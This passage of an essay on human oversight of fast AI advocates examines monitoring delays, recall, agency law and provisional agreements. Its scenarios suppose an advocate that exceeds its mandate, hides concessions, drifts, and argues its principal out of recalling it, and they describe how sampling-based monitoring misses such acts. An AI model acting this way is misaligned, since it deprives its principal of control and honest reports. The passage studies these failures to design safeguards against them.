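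The right timetable depends on the speed ratio. At k = 1,000, a sample collected over a week spans 19 years of debate. She can use the random sample to judge how reliable the advocate has been, but too late to prevent much. She could split the half hour into three ten-minute checks, at breakfast, at midday and before bed, and rely on the alarms overnight. If there are more votes than she can read, the list should start with those hardest to reverse.

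This routine would probably miss a single damaging disclosure. If the advocate reveals the principal's shortest acceptable wait in an ordinary speech, the disclosure won't appear in any vote or commitment, and the members who benefit won't tell her. The chance that it is among the 22 contributions she samples at random that day is about one in 3,900. She would have to depend on the second AI, which may classify the remark as harmless.

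The routine is also poor at finding what the advocate failed to do. If the advocate never mentions Ana's best argument, checking its contributions for errors won't reveal the omission. She can ask the software to search for each of her main reasons and report when the advocate last used it, but she can't search for a reply that nobody thought of. She also wouldn't see that a stronger advocate could have won better terms. People in Anthropic's market generally failed to notice this even when they could compare results.

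Even if Ana found no errors in a month of random samples, she could be 95% confident only that the advocate's error rate was below about 0.45%, which still allows up to 390 misstatements a day. If she finds a serious error, she has to decide whether to recall the advocate and find out whether the assembly can still undo what it agreed to.

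## Recalling an advocate and undoing what it agreed to

Suppose Ana finds a serious error in her half hour of checking. Her mandate required the advocate to ask before accepting a wait of less than 60 years, but it promised to accept 55 without asking her. She can recall the advocate at once, but the promise may be hours old, and other members may have relied on it for what they experienced as months.

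### How long an error runs

Assume that Ana checks once a day and needs two hours to decide whether to recall the advocate. If an error is equally likely at any moment, she finds it after 12 hours on average and acts after 14. With T hours between checks and d hours to decide:

average delay = T/2 + d

longest delay = T + d

At k = 1,000, the advocate gets 14,000 hours, or 583 days, of debate in 14 hours. If a new argument comes up once a week, as assumed earlier, the members will have answered 83 by then, and some of those answers may depend on the error.

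| How Ana finds out | Average delay | Average delay in debate time | Longest delay | Longest delay in debate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check a day | 14 hours | 583 days | 26 hours | 3 years |
| Checks at 7 am, 1 pm and 11 pm | 6.2 hours | 257 days | 12 hours | 500 days |
| An alarm that reaches her at once | 2 hours | 83 days | 2 hours | 83 days |

Even with a perfect alarm, 83 days of debate pass before Ana acts, because she still needs two hours to think. To act within one day of debate, she would have to decide in 86 seconds. The table's figures also depend on her noticing the error the first time she looks. If each daily check has a 50% chance of revealing it, the average delay is 38 hours, or more than four years of debate.

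At k = 10, a 14-hour delay lasts about six days for the members, and recall alone might be enough. At k = 1,000, Ana also needs a way to undo earlier promises.

### Recall in politics

Under an imperative mandate, voters' instructions bind their representative, and voters can remove a representative who ignores them. Vandamme (2020), in *Can the Recall Improve Electoral Representation?*, traces recall back to the Roman Republic. The founders of the first representative governments in Europe and the United States rejected recall because, like Burke, they wanted representatives to use their own judgment. Where recall exists today, it usually starts with a petition. If enough people sign, voters decide whether to remove the representative. If they do, either a new election follows or a substitute named in advance takes over.

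Removing a representative doesn't undo what that person did in office. A law that passed with a recalled member's vote stays in force until the legislature repeals it, and people can rely on it in the meantime. If the assembly followed the same rule, a planet that Ana's advocate had helped open to settlers would stay open.

Political recall is also slow. In June 2016, campaigners began trying to recall Aaron Persky, a California judge who had given a student six months in prison for sexual assault. Voters removed Persky two years later. At k = 1,000, an advocate gets through two years in about 17.5 hours, not much longer than Ana's average delay.

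Most attempts to recall elected officials fail. Ballotpedia (2026), an American reference site on elections, found that campaigns targeted an average of 358 US officials a year from 2010 to 2025 and removed 17% of them. In the first half of 2026, according to Ellis (2026), campaigns targeted 329 officials, but only 34 faced a vote. Voters removed 79% of those 34, or 8% of all officials targeted. The 8% understates the pressure on officials, because some campaigns were unfinished and some officials resign to avoid a vote. Campaigns that reach a vote can also fail. In Taiwan in 2025, campaigners forced votes on 31 legislators from one party and removed none, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's Great Recall Movement Is Officially Over* (2025).

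Ana doesn't need a petition, so her main obstacle is noticing the problem. But she should make sure nobody else can block the recall. Ellis describes two American cities where council members voted against recall resolutions even though the campaigners had met the requirements, and the campaigners had to go to court. Ana could have the same trouble if she can't recall her advocate unless the company that runs it cooperates.

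She also shouldn't need to prove misconduct. British voters can recall a member of parliament only in defined circumstances, such as a prison sentence or a long enough suspension from the House of Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Peterborough MP Fiona Onasanya removed in first successful Recall Petition*. Such limits make it harder for a losing party to use recall to reverse an election. An advocate has only one principal, so recalling it doesn't override anyone else's choice of representative.

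### Whether the threat of recall changes behaviour

The best evidence that recall affects officials comes from the campaign to recall Judge Persky. *Collateral Damage from a Targeted Recall Campaign*, by Gordon and Yntiso, examines criminal sentences in six California counties. Immediately after the campaign was announced, other judges' sentences became about 30% more severe, measured as a share of the maximum sentence. The recall vote had no detectable effect, perhaps because judges already expected Persky to lose.

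The increase was largest for non-sexual violent crimes, although the campaign was about a sexual assault. Judges reacted to the threat in cases unrelated to the original complaint. Similarly, if a company retrained its model after a well-publicised recall, thousands of other advocates might become more stubborn overnight, including on subjects about which their principals had no complaint.

Evidence on whether recall makes politicians more accountable is mixed. Zhu (2023), in *Incentive Effect of Legislative Recall Elections*, cites studies that found a limited gain, no gain, or a decline. Zhu tried to measure the effect of recall by comparing Taiwanese legislators whom a reform had exposed to it with others who remained effectively immune. The study assumed that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform, but this assumption didn't hold, so Zhu couldn't identify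 an effect.

Vandamme also finds no clear evidence that recall makes representatives more responsive, partly because voters rarely use it. He thinks having the option could still increase people's trust in representation. Ana might feel better about sending an advocate she can recall, but that won't protect her from one that doesn't care about keeping its job.

### Votes that people can take back

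In liquid democracy, a voter can cast a vote directly or delegate it to someone else, who can pass it on again. The voter can withdraw the delegation at any time, without a petition or campaign. Withdrawal affects only votes that are still open, so people who relied on the result of a closed vote can continue to do so.

Withdrawing a delegation also returns the vote to someone who may not use it. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reports that elections on local budgets typically draw 1% to 3% of eligible residents. If Ana recalls her advocate and goes back to sleep, her vote will go unused for most of a year of debate. She should name a substitute in advance, as some recall systems do.

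Easy withdrawal can also make a system unstable. In an example from *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), A delegates to B, B to C, and C back to A. Even without such a loop, voters who keep looking for a better delegate may never settle on one. Human voters take time to change their minds, but fast advocates allowed to pass votes on might reassign them thousands of times in a night. Ana's mandate avoids this by forbidding her advocate to hand its role to another agent.

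### What the law of agency does with earlier promises

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has detailed rules for promises an agent makes before or after losing its authority. Lawyers wrote these rules for people and companies, but an assembly could adopt similar ones for advocates.

A principal can generally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. One exception to the right to revoke is a power granted as security for a debt or duty. Another member might ask for such a power over Ana's vote, to guarantee that she keeps a bargain. Her mandate rightly rules this out by forbidding any limit on her future votes.

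Revoking an agent's authority doesn't cancel earlier promises that the agent had authority to make. If the agent exceeded its authority, the result depends on what the other party could reasonably believe. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, part of a set of model rules for international contracts, gives the example of a branch manager who, without permission, hires a builder to redecorate an office. The company has to honour the contract because branch managers normally have that power, which lawyers call apparent authority.

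A member who can't see Ana's private limits is in the builder's position, so Ana could be bound by a 55-year wait she never authorised. Publishing those limits would weaken her bargaining position, so she should instead announce that her advocate can make only provisional agreements. No member could then reasonably believe that the advocate could bind her.

Apparent authority can also outlast a recall. Under the UNIDROIT rules, the end of an agent's authority doesn't affect third parties until they know or ought to know about it. If Ana's notice takes ten minutes to reach the assembly, her former advocate has another week of debate to make promises that might bind her, compared with 17 minutes if the notice takes one second.

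*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes limiting this period with a control system that sends the revocation to the software of everyone who deals with the agent. That software then rejects anything the agent tries to do. The system records when each party received the notice, and a contract settles in advance who bears any losses incurred before the notice arrived.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. UNIDROIT's rules prevent some abuses of this power:

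- The other party may refuse a partial ratification, so Ana couldn't insist on keeping two untouched planets while rejecting the shorter wait she gave for them.
- She can't withdraw her approval once the other party knows about it.
- The other party can set a reasonable deadline, after which she can no longer ratify.
- Someone who didn't know that the agent lacked authority can back out before she ratifies. Otherwise she could wait to see how events turned out and then choose.

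The assembly would have to measure the deadline in human time, or Ana might have only minutes to answer.

### Helpers and messages already on their way

Ana's advocate may have used other AI agents to research guard stations or draft proposals. If she recalls only the advocate, those agents may keep working. If she stops every agent it instructed, she may also shut down a research agent that other members' advocates are using.

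*VERA* (2026) offers a precise rule for this. Draw a network, G, in which each link is a grant of authority, and let e be the link that the principal withdraws. If reach(G) is the set of agents with a chain of authority leading to them, then:

agents to stop = those in reach(G) that are not in reach(G without e)

A drafting agent that worked only for Ana's advocate would stop, while the shared researcher would continue under its other source of authority. This version of the rule assumes that one source is enough. If an agent needs approval from two principals, losing either approval should stop it.

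Stopping the right agents doesn't retrieve what they have already sent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a message, a reservation or a transaction ready to go through can survive even when every agent down the chain loses its authority. If the advocate has cast a vote that will be counted tomorrow, the assembly has to cancel that vote separately.

Authority that expires automatically limits some of these problems. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes grants of authority that expire at a set time, that apply only under certain conditions, or that need approval from several principals. If Ana had to renew her advocate's authority every 26 hours, it would lapse when she was too ill to renew it, and the advocate could not keep representing her for decades of its own time.

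### Agreements that wait for the principal

An assembly can avoid many disputes over recall by making commitments provisional, so that nothing binds Ana until a waiting period in human time has passed. These are the main differences:

| Form of recall | What happens to earlier acts | What happens to people who relied on them |
|---|---|---|
| Recall election | They stand until the legislature changes them | They can rely on existing law until then |
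| Withdrawal in liquid democracy | Closed votes stand, and open votes can change | They can rely on closed votes |
| Revocation in agency law | Authorised promises stand, and others may bind through apparent authority or ratification | The law protects them if they had no reason to know of the problem |
| Rejection of a provisional agreement | The agreement never takes effect | They knew the risk before they relied on it |

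The period for rejecting an agreement has to cover the longest delay, not the average one. If Ana checks once a day and takes two hours to decide, the period must be at least 26 hours. If it were 14 hours, her average delay, half of the agreements would become final before she could reject them.

The cost to fast members depends on the speed ratio:

| Speed ratio | Cost of 26 hours (one check a day) | Cost of 12 hours (three checks a day) |
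|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 days | 5 days |
| 142 | 154 days | 71 days |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 500 days |

Three years is a long time to wait for one person's approval, but the members can deal with other matters in the meantime. The assembly can also have many agreements pending at once, rather than settling them one at a time.

Undoing agreements is harder when they depend on one another. If each of ten decisions had to become final before the next could begin, the waiting periods alone would take nearly 30 years of the members' time. The advocates could instead make all ten decisions provisionally and submit them together. But if Ana has a 95% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others, the chance that she accepts all ten is about 60%. Rejecting an early decision could waste years of work that depended on it.

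A 26-hour delay hardly matters for the planets. Christiano's rough estimate implies that it loses about three trillionths of the value at stake. Almost all of the burden falls on the members who have to live through the wait, unless they can pause their own hardware. A rogue expedition would make the delay matter more, so the assembly needs an exception for emergencies, limited to actions it can reverse.

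The waiting period should therefore depend on the stakes and on how hard the decision is to undo:

| Type of decision | Example | Waiting period | Members' wait at k = 1,000 | If Ana doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, easy to reverse | Choosing the next topic | None | None | It stands |
| Low stakes, hard to reverse | Spending a small research budget | 12 hours | 500 days | It lapses |
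| High stakes, easy to reverse | Building a guard station without settlers | 26 hours | 3 years | It takes effect |
| High stakes, hard to reverse | Opening a planet to settlers | 7 days | 19 years | It lapses |

These periods are judgment calls, and the 12-hour period works only if Ana checks three times a day. Members in a hurry will tend to describe their proposals as easy to reverse, so the assembly should use the longer period when anyone disputes the classification. It should also agree on these rules before the debate starts, perhaps as one of the early agreements that protect slow deliberators, because Ana won't be able to bargain for the rules once the others have sped up.

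### Delegates that return with a proposal

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes negotiating agents whose promises would rarely need to be undone. Each agent would read background documents, ask its principal about uncertain preferences and plan a negotiating strategy. It would then talk to the other agents through a neutral mediator, which could hear private information from each side without passing it on.

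The delegate checks with its principal when it faces an important question and isn't confident it can predict the principal's answer. At the end it brings back a proposal and an analysis of the trade-offs, including why it would be hard to get more, and the principal decides whether to accept. If Ana's advocate worked like this, she would learn about the 55-year wait while it was still an offer she could refuse.

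The sketch assumes that the principal can answer without holding everyone up. If the planet negotiation involved two interim questions and a final proposal, and each took 26 hours, the assembly would wait almost nine years at k = 1,000. An advocate could shorten this by negotiating several complete packages before returning, so Ana could choose among them in one sitting.

Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't available yet, and that nobody has solved the problem of making an agent serve its principal's real interests rather than seek quick approval. It suggests practising on small matters, such as office temperature.

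### A right to use an agent, and to dismiss it

Ana can recall her advocate safely only if she keeps her own place in the assembly. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a legal right for people to use AI agents on digital platforms. The user could revoke the agent's authority. The agent would represent the user without taking over the account, and it could do only what the user is already allowed to do and has authorised. The right would concern how the user acts, so it would create no new powers on the platform.

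In the assembly, this means that Ana keeps her seat whoever speaks from it. Zhang and Xu think that revoking an agent should cancel its credentials and stop any action in progress, without closing the user's account. They would also require separate confirmation for risky actions, including irreversible payments and legally binding submissions, which is similar to making the advocate ask before a final vote.

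Under their preferred system, a platform could refuse a certified agent for being unsafe, but not merely for being automated. In 13 of 14 versions of their economic model, the best certified system produced more total benefit than giving full control to either platforms or users. The parameter values were illustrative, so the result supports the logic of the proposal but doesn't estimate its real benefits.

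If the host of an assembly can suspend unsafe advocates, it could misuse that power to silence Ana's shortly before a vote. Zhang and Xu would require emergency suspensions to have a time limit, recorded technical reasons and a chance to appeal. At k = 1,000, Ana would miss 42 days of debate during even a one-hour suspension, so the assembly should postpone any irreversible vote until she has had time to respond.

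### How recall can fail

An advocate might talk Ana out of recalling it. It knows her views in detail, has had most of a year to prepare its defence, and may be a better persuader than any human she has met. If it first explains why 55 years was a good result, she may never decide whether to recall it. She should therefore suspend it before hearing its explanation. It could then submit a short written defence as half of a two-sided briefing.

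Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, a principal's consent excuses an agent's disloyalty only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed the facts that would matter to the principal's decision. Likewise, if Ana keeps her advocate because she doesn't know about a concession it hid from her, the assembly shouldn't treat her decision as approval of that concession.

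Ana might also approve agreements out of habit. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) studied online organisations that make decisions through blockchain voting, and found that most approved more than 90% of proposals. A high approval rate doesn't prove that voters were careless, since the proposals may have been good, or their authors may have submitted only those likely to pass. For the same reason, Ana can't tell from her own approval rate whether she is paying attention. The planted errors that test her attention should therefore include an occasional fake agreement that clearly breaks her mandate.

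A principal who tolerates unauthorized deals can also become legally bound by later ones. In one of UNIDROIT's examples, a finance chief repeatedly makes deals without authority and the board allows it. When a later deal with a bank goes badly, the bank can hold the company to it, because the board's acquiescence made the finance chief appear to have authority. If Ana overlooks small breaches for a week, the other members will have seen 19 years of them. She should object to each breach in writing, even when she is happy to accept the result.

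Recall could also become a way to escape fair bargains. Suppose Ana's advocate, acting within its mandate, gives up 20 years of waiting in exchange for two untouched planets. During the 26-hour waiting period, the other members have three more years of discoveries and arguments, and Ana might cancel if any of these made the bargain less attractive. The longer the period is in the members' time, the more valuable it is to be able to cancel without penalty.

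Letting the other side withdraw during the same period would make the arrangement fairer, as would requiring the principal to accept or reject the whole bargain. The assembly could also allow unlimited cancellations when an advocate has broken its mandate but only a few when the principal has changed her mind. This would limit opportunism, but it might discourage her from correcting an honest mistake about her own values.

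Finally, a replacement may fail the same way as the advocate it replaces. If the first one drifted because of its model's prior, a new one on the same model would probably drift too. With the steady pull described earlier, it could set off the same alarm within half an hour, unless Ana chose a different model or gave it a stronger anchor.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the advocate accepts the 55-year wait at 3 am. Ana finds out when she checks at 7 am, after 167 days of debate. The agreement is provisional until 5 am the next day. She could proceed as follows.

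1. **Freeze.** Ana presses a button that suspends the advocate's authority to make agreements, and the assembly's software notifies every member. The software also cancels any votes the advocate has lodged that nobody has counted yet, and stops helpers that have no other source of authority. UNIDROIT's rules let an agent that has lost its authority keep doing what is necessary to prevent harm to its principal. Similarly, the assembly could let a substitute oppose irreversible motions for Ana, but not agree to anything.

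2. **Review.** She reads the passages that led to the promise, the advocate's defence and the case against it. She needs to establish whether the advocate broke its mandate, misunderstood her, drifted, or heard an argument that she might accept. She should also look for related promises, since one error may have affected several negotiations. The others keep debating in the meantime, so the freeze should also postpone any irreversible vote that she could change.

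3. **Correct or replace.** If the mandate was unclear, she can rewrite it and restart the same advocate from the new version. If the advocate misled her or ignored a clear limit, she should replace it. A new interview would prolong the delay, so she needs a substitute that has already interviewed her and passed her test, preferably on a different model. It should learn about the debate from the original record rather than the old advocate's notes. An emulation should lose its authority without losing its life.

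4. **Reopen affected decisions.** Ana rejects the 55-year agreement before the deadline, and the assembly looks for later decisions that depended on it. A decision with enough independent support can stand, much as a helper with another source of authority can keep working. If a motion passed by 60 votes to 41, changing her vote would leave it at 59 to 42. But the assembly should still reopen it if other members voted yes because her advocate had offered the 55-year wait.

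Reopening a decision can hurt members who did nothing wrong. Under UNIDROIT's rules, an agent that acts without authority has to compensate anyone who reasonably believed it had that authority. An AI advocate may have no money, so Zhang and Xu would hold the provider responsible when the advocate exceeds its instructions, perhaps with insurance or a bond to cover the compensation. The account holder would be responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. In an assembly with provisional agreements, members should usually bear any losses from acting before the waiting period ended, because they knew that Ana could still say no.
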